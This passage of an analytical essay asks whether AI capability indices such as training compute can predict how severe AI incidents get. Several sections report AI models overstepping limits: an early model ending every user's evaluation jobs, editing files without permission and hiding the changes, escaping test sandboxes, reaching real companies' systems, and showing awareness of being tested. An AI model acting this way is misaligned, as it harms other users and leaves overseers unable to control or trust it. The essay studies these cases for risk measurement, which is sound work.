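The cut-points θk, one for each level above the lowest, come from the data, so nobody has to assume how far apart the levels are. Each additional unit of x multiplies the odds of reaching level k or higher by e^β. If one unit doubled the odds for direct financial harm, the share of incidents rated above 1 would rise from about 22% to 36%, and the share rated 5 from 0.7% to 1.3%.

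This model assumes that a one-point rise in the index multiplies the odds of exceeding each severity level by the same factor. Most of the incidents are at the bottom of the scale, so the estimate for catastrophes mostly reflects the difference between negligible and minor harm. Letting β vary by level would avoid this, but the estimate for the top level would then depend on ten incidents. Ordinal regression can show whether incidents involving more capable systems tend to be worse, but it can't give the chance of a $1 billion loss because it puts everything beyond the last cut-point into one category.

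### Losses in money or people

That kind of extrapolation requires an amount, which some records include. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. A man in Indore lost about $2,000 to a cloned voice, a trading bot transferred $200,000 in tokens after a user sent it a prompt in Morse code, and a senior in Ontario lost nearly $1 million to a deepfake of Mark Carney. Another record concerns a platform used by scam networks whose proceeds totaled $75 million. Only the last amount passes the $1 million threshold used earlier, and it combines many frauds across whole networks.

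Counting people has the same difficulty. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbot incidents and had a language model estimate how many harms each matching record represented. The model estimated two harms for the two records from 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for the twelve from 2025. Nearly all of the increase comes from two records, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot personas. A GPD fitted to these counts would have a very large ξ, mainly because an editor had put a population-wide problem into one record.

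*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as an unsolved question whether one model harming many people across many deployments is one incident or many. The AI Incident Database's rules allow a record for a whole campaign alongside records for individual events within it, so an analyst could accidentally count the same loss twice. An insurer would probably group losses by common cause, because one faulty model update could trigger thousands of claims at once.

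Combining financial damage and casualties into one measure of severity requires putting a dollar value on each casualty. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold for critical harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, which implies $10 million per casualty. Modeling the two separately is safer, although it makes the samples even smaller.

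Incidents with only a rough loss amount can still help fit the model. If reports put a loss between $2 million and $10 million, the analyst can use the GPD's probability of a loss in that range. The same method would work for ratings wherever a level's written criteria specify a range of money or casualties.

### Which model's index belongs to the incident?

Each loss also needs an index value for the AI system involved. The editors' guide calls for the product or model "when known", and most titles in Atherton's list name only a product such as ChatGPT or Grok, or mention only "AI-generated" material. The AI Incident Database has an entry for records that involve "unknown generative AI tools". According to MIT AI Risk Initiative, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. Some indices do not apply to these systems; a voice cloner, for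 example, has no time horizon.

A product name can cover very different systems. Using OpenAI's figures and some simplifying assumptions, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave undesired responses in about 60% of conversations about suicide or self-harm in early 2025, and in about 8% by the last quarter. The incident date helps narrow down the version, but it can be imprecise. Several dates in Atherton's list fall on the first of a month, probably because the editor did not know the day. If task length doubles every four months, a six-month error in the date changes the index by a factor of 2.8.

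When the model version is unknown, an analyst can use the index of the best model available at the time. This can greatly change the forecast when attackers use a weaker model. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported attacks with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. Atherton lists two incidents from July 2026 that may be such cases, a ransomware operation driven by a language model and an AI-assisted extortion attempt against a cloud account. Neither title includes a model or a loss, so the example below uses invented numbers.

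Suppose last year's attackers used the best model available, which could complete two-hour tasks, and the scale σ of their exceedances over a $1 million threshold was $1 million. This year's attackers use an open model that can complete four-hour tasks, while the best model can complete 16-hour tasks, and σ is now $2 million. The severity model uses the logarithm of task length, and ξ is 0.5. For next year, assume that task length doubles three more times for both the best model and open models, and that attackers keep using open ones.

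| | Index of the model used | Index of the best model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacks | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| This year's attacks | 4 hours | 16 hours |
| Growth in σ per doubling of task length | 2 times | 1.26 times |
| Forecast σ for next year | $16 million | $4 million |
| Chance that an exceedance passes $101 million | 5.9% | 0.55% |

Both versions fit the past data perfectly, yet one makes a loss above $101 million more than ten times as likely as the other. If attackers instead switched to the best model next year, the first version would forecast a scale of $64 million, while the second would still forecast $4 million because its forecast does not depend on which model they use.

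The index of the model used in an incident is the better default because it is closer to the cause of the harm. However, attackers add tools that make a model more effective than its score suggests, and defenders may be using the best available model to limit the damage. The index of the best available model is easier to obtain, but it rises so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from the effect of time.

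With enough identified cases, one could test the choice. Let F be the logarithm of the best model's task length on the date of the incident, and L the amount by which the model involved falls short of it on the same logarithmic scale. Then fit

log σ = β0 + β1·F − β2·L

If β2 equals β1, only the ability of the model used matters. If β2 is zero, the gap between that model and the best one has no effect, so the best model's index is enough. Attacks with cheap open models are especially useful for telling these cases apart, because they show what weaker systems do when stronger ones exist.

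When the model involved in an incident is unknown, it is better to average over the models that could plausibly have been involved, much as Faulkner and colleagues averaged over rainfall, than to drop the incident. Investigators are more likely to identify the model after a large loss than after a small one, so dropping these incidents would skew the sample toward large losses.

### What existing forecasts predict

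Published forecasts mostly predict the number of incidents. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) extends the OECD monitor's monthly counts to 2030 under three scenarios. Those counts cover January 2018 to October 2024 and rose from about 20 to a peak of 844. Incidents and hazards pass 2,500 a month in the worst scenario, reach about 1,000 in the middle one, and fall below the level at the time of the study in the best. The projections use only past counts, and the OECD changed its collection method in November 2024, just after the series ends.

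Forecasts from the AI Incident Database have a similar weakness, because the database's growth depends partly on what its editors look for. Atherton explains that the 2026 batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because he chose to search the local press there and worked backwards. The autonomous-vehicle study also forecasts a count, about 0.8 incidents a month.

Cebrian and colleagues do model severity in a separate simulation, which compares ways for regulators to prioritise reports. They draw the potential damage behind each report from a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, with parameters equivalent to a ξ of 0.33 for reports from the general community, 0.5 for crowdsourced reports and 0.67 for expert reports. The covariate in this severity model is who made the report, and the team chose the parameter values instead of estimating them from losses.

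Other work tracks severity over time. The weighted vehicle series does this, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that severity ratings for toxic and malicious content have risen over the past seven years, with fewer "negligible" ratings each year. As of early December 2026, no published model of AI incident severity appears to use a capability index as a covariate. Wong and colleagues could base their prior on other coasts, but an analyst estimating β1 for AI incidents has no earlier estimates to use for a prior.

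## How could greater capability make a failure worse, or less bad?

There are no earlier estimates of β1, so even its sign has to be inferred from how AI systems cause harm, and there are arguments for both signs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls it the best-aligned model the company had released, meaning that it most reliably behaved as intended, but also says it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them. The card compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can put clients in greater danger by leading harder climbs in more remote places.

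### From ability to harm

The steps between what a system can do and the damage it causes form a chain:

ability → tendency to misbehave → permissions → number of people reached → safeguards → harm

An incident Anthropic reported involves every link. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job on a server. The model could end jobs (ability), did so recklessly despite warnings to be careful (tendency), and had access to other people's jobs (permissions). It took down all similar evaluations for all users (people reached), and no check stopped it in time (safeguards). With access to only the researcher's own jobs, the same mistake would have done far less damage. In deliberate misuse, the user supplies the harmful intention, and the relevant tendency is the model's willingness to help.

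Training compute, benchmark scores and time horizon all concern ability, the autonomy level concerns permissions, and deployment scale concerns the number of people reached. None of the five candidates measures the tendency to misbehave or the safeguards. If a statistical model uses one index as its covariate, the estimated effect of that index will therefore include the effect of any change in either that happened at the same time.

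Suppose each doubling of task length doubles the scale σ, but developers improve their safeguards enough each time to cancel the increase. The estimated β1 will then be zero. If σ started at $1 million, the model will still predict $1 million after three doublings, but σ will be $8 million if someone removes the safeguards.

Equally capable products can also have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Their training compute is therefore the same, yet only vetted organisations can use Mythos directly for work such as writing exploits. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead, which for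 cybersecurity is Opus 4.8. An incident recorded under Fable's name may therefore reflect the ability of a weaker model.

### Routes to worse harm

The most direct way greater capability can make a failure worse is by letting a system carry out harder harmful acts. External testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had managed. Mythos Preview failed on a simulation of industrial control systems, and it did not find a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program.

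Three months later, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts the incident. Greater ability can change the permissions link because a barrier that contains one model may not contain a better one. The permissions written in a policy can therefore differ from what the system can actually reach.

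In other cases the barrier was missing from the start. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the models was an early version of Opus 4.6, which is weaker than Mythos Preview. The models needed some skill to break in, but an ability index does not measure whether a connection has been left open.

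People also delegate more to systems that work well. Anthropic's staff came to use Mythos Preview broadly, often with more powerful access and less frequent human involvement than earlier models had. Part of the effect of ability therefore comes from the broader permissions that more capable systems receive. If a regression includes both ability and autonomy level, the coefficient on ability leaves out that part, because it compares systems with the same permissions. An insurer estimating how next year's models will affect losses needs the whole effect, including that of the extra work people will hand over.

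Errors by capable systems can also be harder to notice, because the systems often solve problems in ways that an average user finds unintuitive. Sometimes the systems hide what they did. An early version of Mythos Preview edited files without permission and then kept the changes out of the project's history. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, and none with the final version. Even without concealment, late detection can turn a small loss into an exceedance. An accounting error that costs $50,000 a day does $100,000 of damage if someone spots it after two days, and $3 million if it takes sixty.

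### Routes to milder harm

A more capable system should make fewer mistakes, but this mainly reduces how often incidents happen. It reduces severity only if the system avoids large mistakes in particular, or catches its errors before the damage grows. Making fewer mistakes can even raise the average severity of the remaining incidents. Suppose 100 incidents exceed the loss threshold, of which 90 are mistakes costing $2 million each and ten are deliberate attacks costing $20 million each. If a better model eliminates 80 of the mistakes, total losses fall from $380 million to $220 million, but the average loss rises from $3.8 million to $11 million. The estimated effect of capability on severity would then be positive, although no individual incident had become worse.

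Recorded causes have been shifting in this direction. In the MIT tracker, the share of incidents attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. The share caused intentionally rose every year, as did the share caused by people rather than AI systems and the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation.

The falling share of capability failures does not show that they became less common. If there were 40 such failures among 100 incidents in one year and 80 among 400 in a later one, their share would halve while their number doubled. Video, voice and image generators also made up a growing share of the systems in the data. When a fraudster deceives someone with a cloned voice, the system has worked as the fraudster wanted, so more incidents of this kind will lower the share of capability failures even if other systems fail as often as before.

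Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, sorted 499 incidents by hand and found a similar pattern. Most arose from how people used the system, with malicious use prominent among the causes, and most harmed someone other than the user. By contrast, Velázquez and colleagues had found that the great majority of 639 incidents involving AI more broadly harmed the person using the system. Intent can affect how many people an incident reaches, because a fraudster, for example, can choose how many to target. But neither the tracker's trends nor this comparison shows that intentional incidents are larger. Li and colleagues' data cannot settle this either, because they coded the worst case they could imagine where the actual harm was unclear.

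Greater capability also leads developers to add safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable because of its greater cyber abilities, accepting that this would block some harmless requests. The strongest models may therefore be involved in less severe incidents than their abilities would suggest, as long as the safeguards work.

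### Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2

The tendency to misbehave can fall sharply while ability rises. Anthropic tested how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2 is also better than Opus 5.5 at finding security flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%.

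The rate of going outside the sandbox fell by a factor of almost 13. If those rates carried over to real use with the same permissions, the average harm per violation would have to be almost 13 times as large to cancel the improvement. This result belongs in the rate λ, because the test measured how often violations happened and not how much damage a violation by either model would do. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

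The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, gave the older model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default. That restriction would make the same tendency less dangerous without any change to the model.

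A single misbehaviour rate would also hide differences between kinds of misbehaviour. Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox almost as rarely as Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without production safeguards, it refused a smaller share of malicious user requests than any other model tested. A severity model would need the sandbox rate for accidents and the refusal rate for fraud or hacking.

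### Capability and misbehaviour across many models

Comparisons within one company's product line could reflect that company's training methods, so it helps to look across developers. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the largest comparison here, found a rank correlation of 0.45 in magnitude between general capability and a measure of misalignment among its original 21 models (0 means no consistent relationship and 1 a perfect one). When the study expanded to 40 models, the correlation shrank to 0.16. Among the 19 added models alone, it was 0.07 in the opposite direction.

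The correlation of 0.45 across 21 models is very uncertain. If each model were an independent observation, the 95% interval would run from roughly zero to 0.74, and the interval for the 40-model correlation would run from about −0.16 to 0.45. The real uncertainty is greater because models from one developer share data and training methods. Within individual developers, the correlations differed in sign and averaged close to zero.

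*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) tested whether capability was related to misbehavior in a simulated market where 12 leading models ran vending businesses and emailed one another. It measured capability as the profit each model made when operating alone. More profitable models did not misbehave at a higher or lower rate, and they did not single out weaker ones for exploitation. But with only 12 models, a rank correlation must be nearly 0.6 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

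Other experiments measured whether models did what the user wanted, which bears more on accidents than on malice. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), 14 models were almost equally good at carrying out a shopping task, but their scores for identifying what the user wanted varied almost threefold. Models that were good at this in one setting tended to be good at it in others, so this skill appears to be a lasting property of a model that a capability score does not capture. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested command-line agents on tasks containing both useful cues and irrelevant instructions, and the agents often followed both. GPT-5.5 was the most capable but had a comparatively low alignment score, while Claude Opus 4.7's alignment score was much closer to its capability score.

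Some evidence does favour more capable models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was less aligned than the more capable recent Opus and Mythos models. Given this and the weak correlations elsewhere, it is unsafe to assume that the tendency to misbehave either rises or falls with capability, and an analyst who needs to know that tendency should measure it separately. None of these studies measured losses, so a zero correlation is compatible with a large β1 if more capable models do more damage on the rare occasions when they misbehave.

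### Turning test scores into estimates of harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk-modeling method from nuclear power and spaceflight to AI. Assessors trace paths from a system's abilities and other features to harm in society, then estimate how likely each path is and how severe the harm would be, using broad bands such as orders of magnitude. Test results inform these estimates, but they still depend on human judgement because there are too few past failures to calculate the probabilities directly.

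Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* gives a more mechanical procedure for the ability link. The analyst tests the system at several levels of difficulty, plots the success rate at each level, and finds where the curve falls to a chosen rate such as 10%. The difficulty at that point is the system's capability level. A separate threat model lists the combinations of skills that would make a particular attack possible. The system poses the risk if it meets every requirement in at least one combination. Irregular left the task of mapping capability levels to specific risk thresholds for later work.

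One could then estimate the loss in money by multiplying the links. Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year with a given model, that the model can complete the attack in 10% of them, that defences stop 90% of those, and that each successful attack costs $3 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $3 million, or $30 million a year. If a better model can complete the attack in 20% of attempts, the expected loss doubles. If defences then improve to stop 95%, it returns to $30 million.

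In this example, the change in benchmark score raises the number of incidents from ten to 20, but the average loss per successful attack stays at $3 million. A model can therefore convert test scores into total harm without making severity depend on capability. Severity depends on capability only if the score also affects the size of each loss, for instance by bringing larger targets within reach.

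Irregular's combinations of skills suggest that greater capability would raise the possible loss in steps. If an attack on a large network needs three skills and the model has two, improving those two changes little. Once the model acquires the third, the possible loss jumps. The log-linear formula for σ would spread that jump over the whole range of the index, so it would predict too little growth at the point where the model acquires the third skill and too much elsewhere.

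A biology trial of Mythos 5.2 shows that a measure of a model's help can improve while feasibility remains a bottleneck. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz considered the improvement modest and doubted that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden change.

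### Predicting harmful uplift from benchmarks

Harmful uplift is the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure it as a ratio, U, between how well people perform a task with AI and how well they perform it with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Such trials can take months, while new models arrive much faster. They therefore propose predicting the ratio from benchmark scores:

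U ≈ b1·BM1 + b2·BM2 + … + bn·BMn

Each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and the weights b would come from past trials. Developers could then estimate a minor new version's uplift from its scores, and run human trials only as spot checks or when the predicted uplift crosses a danger threshold. The proposal allows different benchmarks for different dangers, since scores on a biology exam may not predict hacking ability.

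There are too few trials to fit this well. The paper's review lists nine public evaluations. Five of them report ratios, which range from 0.94 to 2.5. Within a trial, the ratios rise with newer or larger models. For reconstructing a virus, the ratio was 1.32 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 1.82 with Opus 4 and 1.97 with Opus 4.5. For planning how to acquire a biological weapon, the ratio in one trial was 1.5 with Sonnet 3.7 and 1.7 with Sonnet 4. But the earlier system card for Sonnet 3.7 reported 2.1 for the same kind of task, so the difference between trials was larger than the difference between the two models.

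The ratio is also awkward to predict. If people without AI never succeed, it is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has created a new capability. But a linear regression cannot use an infinite value, so it would have to drop the most worrying cases. An increase in success from 2% to 5% also gives the same ratio as one from 20% to 50%, although the second adds ten times as many successes per hundred attempts. As in the multiplication above, more successes mean more incidents, but not necessarily worse ones.

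### Does severity rise steadily with capability?

In the severity model, the claim is that β1 is positive and constant across the range of the index. The best test would compare losses from systems with different abilities but similar permissions, reach and safeguards. If losses above the threshold were no larger for the more capable systems, and the estimate were precise enough to exclude a meaningful increase, the claim would be false for incidents of that kind.

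The precision matters because too little data can produce a finding of no difference. With 50 exceedances in each group, as in the earlier calculation, even a doubling of the scale is barely detectable. If the data showed a few losses near the bottom of the index, then a jump and no further growth, the word "steadily" would be wrong, but capable systems would still be more dangerous than weak ones.

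A negative β1 in a model where only the scale varies would not by itself refute the idea that greater capability can make failures worse. Greater capability might make ordinary failures smaller while making a few extreme ones possible. UniCredit's losses showed a similar pattern during the financial crisis, when their scale fell but their tail grew heavier. If the scale σ fell from $1 million to $0.8 million while the shape ξ rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of exceedances above $2 million would fall from 44% to 41%, but the share above $101 million would more than quadruple, from 0.04% to 0.17%.

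Open models offer another test, since users can run them without the developer's safeguards. If capability alone determined severity, incidents involving models with the same index value should be about equally bad whether the model was open or closed. If incidents involving open models were consistently worse, the lack of safeguards would be the likelier explanation, though the analyst would first have to check that the attackers in both groups had similar skills and targets.

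## Is training compute a usable index?

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A FLOP meant the same thing in 2012 as it does now, so compute has the fixed unit that Lewis found missing from measures of capability.

### Counting the operations

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe two ways to estimate the total. One uses the hardware:

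C = chips × peak operations per second × seconds of training × share of the peak achieved

The other uses the model's design:

C ≈ 6·N·D

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) active at each step, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run. Passing one token through the model takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more.

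Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed count that includes the extra work on long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak of nearly 10^15 operations per second. If they achieved 40% of that peak, the hardware formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP after about 67 days.

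The two methods of estimating training compute usually agree within a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in compute for the most compute-intensive models at about fivefold a year, so a twofold error is equivalent to about five months of growth, which a severity model could tolerate.

Deciding what to include is harder. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate synthetic training data with another model, because a developer can reuse that data for many models. The Commission's guidelines include it, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A model trained largely on synthetic text can therefore have two very different compute totals, and developers who publish a figure often don't explain how they calculated it.

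### Why regulators use it

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they train it, and cloud companies can check the estimate without seeing the model. Having an estimate in advance helps with forecasting, because an insurer could ask about the models planned for next year. Compute also applies to every trained system, including voice cloners, which have no time horizon. However, a small voice cloner can be enough for a very large fraud.

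Two laws already rely on training compute. One is the EU AI Act, whose *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for such models with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

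California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). It sets a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP and classes developers with more than $500 million in revenue as large (Reason Foundation, *California's AI law works by staying narrow*). From 2027, a state agency must report each year on whether the thresholds need changing.

The EU threshold may also affect the incident data. Developers of models above it must report serious incidents, while outsiders learn about failures of smaller models mostly from the press. If the developers' reports become public and include moderate losses that journalists would have ignored, high-compute models will appear to have milder incidents than they really do.

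### An audit of 62 systems

Compute figures are missing for many of the models an insurer would most want to know about. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data, but concluded that the data could not support forecasts without strong extra assumptions and audited the data instead.

Costa set an evidence cutoff of 12 August 2026 and selected 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open (open-weight). Costa favoured historically important systems and those needed to compare compute with capability. The list was incomplete, and Costa names four omissions. The compute figures came mainly from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, and the time horizons from METR. Costa recorded which measurements existed for each system, then counted how many systems had both measurements in each pair.

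| | Systems | With a compute figure | With a time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 62 systems in the sample, 43 have a training compute figure. The other 19 are all closed, and they include every closed release from 2026. An analyst comparing compute and time horizon on the same incidents would be limited to incidents involving just seven of the models.

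Those seven are also close together in time. One can draw a line through them, but Costa warns that a smooth trend does not show whether compute, algorithms, data or a change in testing produced it. The measurements do not come from independent sources either. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, so a flaw in its tasks could affect all 52, and METR's scale changed between versions.

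Costa's percentages describe only this sample, and developers' private records may be much fuller. The EU law requires developers to document their training compute and give it to regulators on request. The Commission's AI Office could therefore fit models that outside researchers cannot.

### How the gaps bias a fit

Missing compute figures do not always bias a regression. If developers withheld the figure for every training run above a certain size, and for no other reason, the remaining incidents would still give the right slope as long as the regression's formula was correct. The estimate would be less precise, and there would be no data at the top of the range.

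But secrecy also depends on who made the model and when, and both can affect losses in other ways. Suppose the scale σ doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, but closed developers' safeguards halve it.

| Incidents involving | Training compute | True σ | Compute figure public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older closed models | 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | Yes |
| Recent open models | 10^25 FLOP | $4 million | Yes |
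| Recent closed models | 10^26 FLOP | $4 million | No |

With only the first two groups, the analyst would conclude that σ quadruples with each tenfold increase in compute. The model would then predict a scale of $16 million for recent closed models, four times too high. With the threshold and shape used earlier, that error would make a loss above $101 million look more than ten times as likely as it is. Adding a variable for whether a model is open or closed wouldn't help, because every open model in the usable data has more compute than every closed one.

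When a model's training compute is undisclosed, it is better to give it a range of plausible values, average the results over that range, and check how much the answer changes when the range for closed models shifts up or down than to estimate a single value from benchmark results. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such estimates to catch developers who under-report compute. In a severity model, though, an estimate made this way adds no information about compute beyond what the benchmark score already provides.

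### Equal compute in different years

Even a complete set of training compute figures would leave out improvements in how developers use compute. Researchers measure these improvements by how much less compute a new model needs to match an older one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay from Epoch AI, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. This estimate covers all training, including the later stages that published estimates mostly miss.

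Those published estimates range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about sixfold by comparing models within three Llama families to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. Their result ranged from onefold (no improvement) to 50-fold depending on the family. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each capability level with the least compute and finds a much faster rate. All these estimates need compute figures, so gaps in that data affect them just as they affect a severity model.

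A model's "effective compute" is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Take two models that each used 10^25 FLOP, one trained at the end of 2023 and the other at the end of 2026, and suppose σ doubles with each tenfold increase in effective compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute of the 2026 model, in 2023 terms | Its σ compared with the 2023 model |
|---|---|---|
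| 2-fold | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 times |
| 10-fold | 10^28 FLOP | 8 times |
| 50-fold | 1.25 × 10^30 FLOP | 34 times |

A model that uses raw compute would predict the same scale for both systems. One could correct for this by adding the gain to the index:

log10(effective compute) = log10(C) + a·t

Here t is the year a system was trained, not the year of the incident, so a spam filter unchanged since 2015 keeps its 2015 value. The parameter a is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly gain, so a tenfold gain makes a equal to 1.

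The correction assumes that every developer is equally efficient at a given date, which Epoch AI calls clearly false in its essay. It also assumes that the gain is the same for small and large training runs, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that it depends on scale. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. That change accounted for 72% of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute, on a logarithmic scale. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the figures for modern models involve a long extrapolation.

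An analyst could estimate *a* from the losses instead of taking it from this literature. But the date would then be a covariate again, and because date and compute rise together, a few dozen incidents would probably be too few to separate their effects.

### Later training, thinking time and distillation

Compute can even rank two models from the same company in the wrong order. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model (post-training is the training that follows the initial phase of learning to predict text). Yet Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a capability score of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 a 2.09, a difference equal to about a year of progress by the best models.

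GPT-5 gets the higher score at its high reasoning setting, where it uses more computation on each answer. Training compute does not include this computation. If one customer runs an agent briefly and another runs it for hours on a problem, the index is the same for both, although the second agent may be able to do much more damage.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, further weakens the connection between training compute and capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. One could add some of the stronger model's compute to the new model's total, but it is unclear how much. Erben and colleagues would count only the operations the stronger model performs during the new model's training, not those used to train the stronger model.

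It can be hard to know what a compute figure leaves out, as the Chinese developer Moonshot shows. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the company's president, Yutong Zhang, said it could not simply scale up compute and had to focus on research and efficiency. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios instead accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Either efficiency research or distillation would make K3 more capable than its compute suggests. But K3 was still far behind American models at exploiting security flaws, so its general ability was a poor guide to that danger.

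### A change in hazard that compute does not register

Suppose a developer tries to make a model less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training data, and the model's score on a hacking test falls from 90% to 80%. Its failure rate then doubles from 10% to 20%.

The formula 6·N·D estimates training compute from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), regardless of what the text is about. If a developer removed some material from the training data and replaced it with the same number of tokens of cooking recipes, the compute would not change. If the developer removed the material without replacing it, the compute would fall only in proportion to the data removed. In both cases, a severity model that uses compute as its index would predict almost the same losses for the versions trained with and without the material.

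It is unclear how much the removal would reduce actual losses. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time. If the model were open-weight, users could also try to train the missing skill back in, probably with far less compute than the original training took.

### A filter is not a slope

Supporters of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk". It recommends compute as an initial filter because regulators can measure it early and use it to select models for closer examination. Whether a model needs more safety measures would depend on direct tests of its capabilities. The Commission likewise calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities",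 according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Erben and colleagues would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP to keep the number manageable. Mistakes are tolerable in a filter like this, because a harmless model that it selects only gets an unnecessary evaluation, and the EU has another route for designating a dangerous model that it misses. This matters for models such as DeepSeek's, which fall below California's threshold even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than similar American models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out.

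Compute could work well as a filter and still have no stable β1 in a severity model. A filter only has to separate the largest models from the rest at one time, and regulators can move the threshold as methods improve. β1 measures how much worse losses get with each tenfold increase in compute, and that relationship has to hold across years and developers.

One way to use compute as its supporters intend is to compare only models trained in the same year, by giving each year its own starting level:

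log σ = β0(year) + β1·log10(C)

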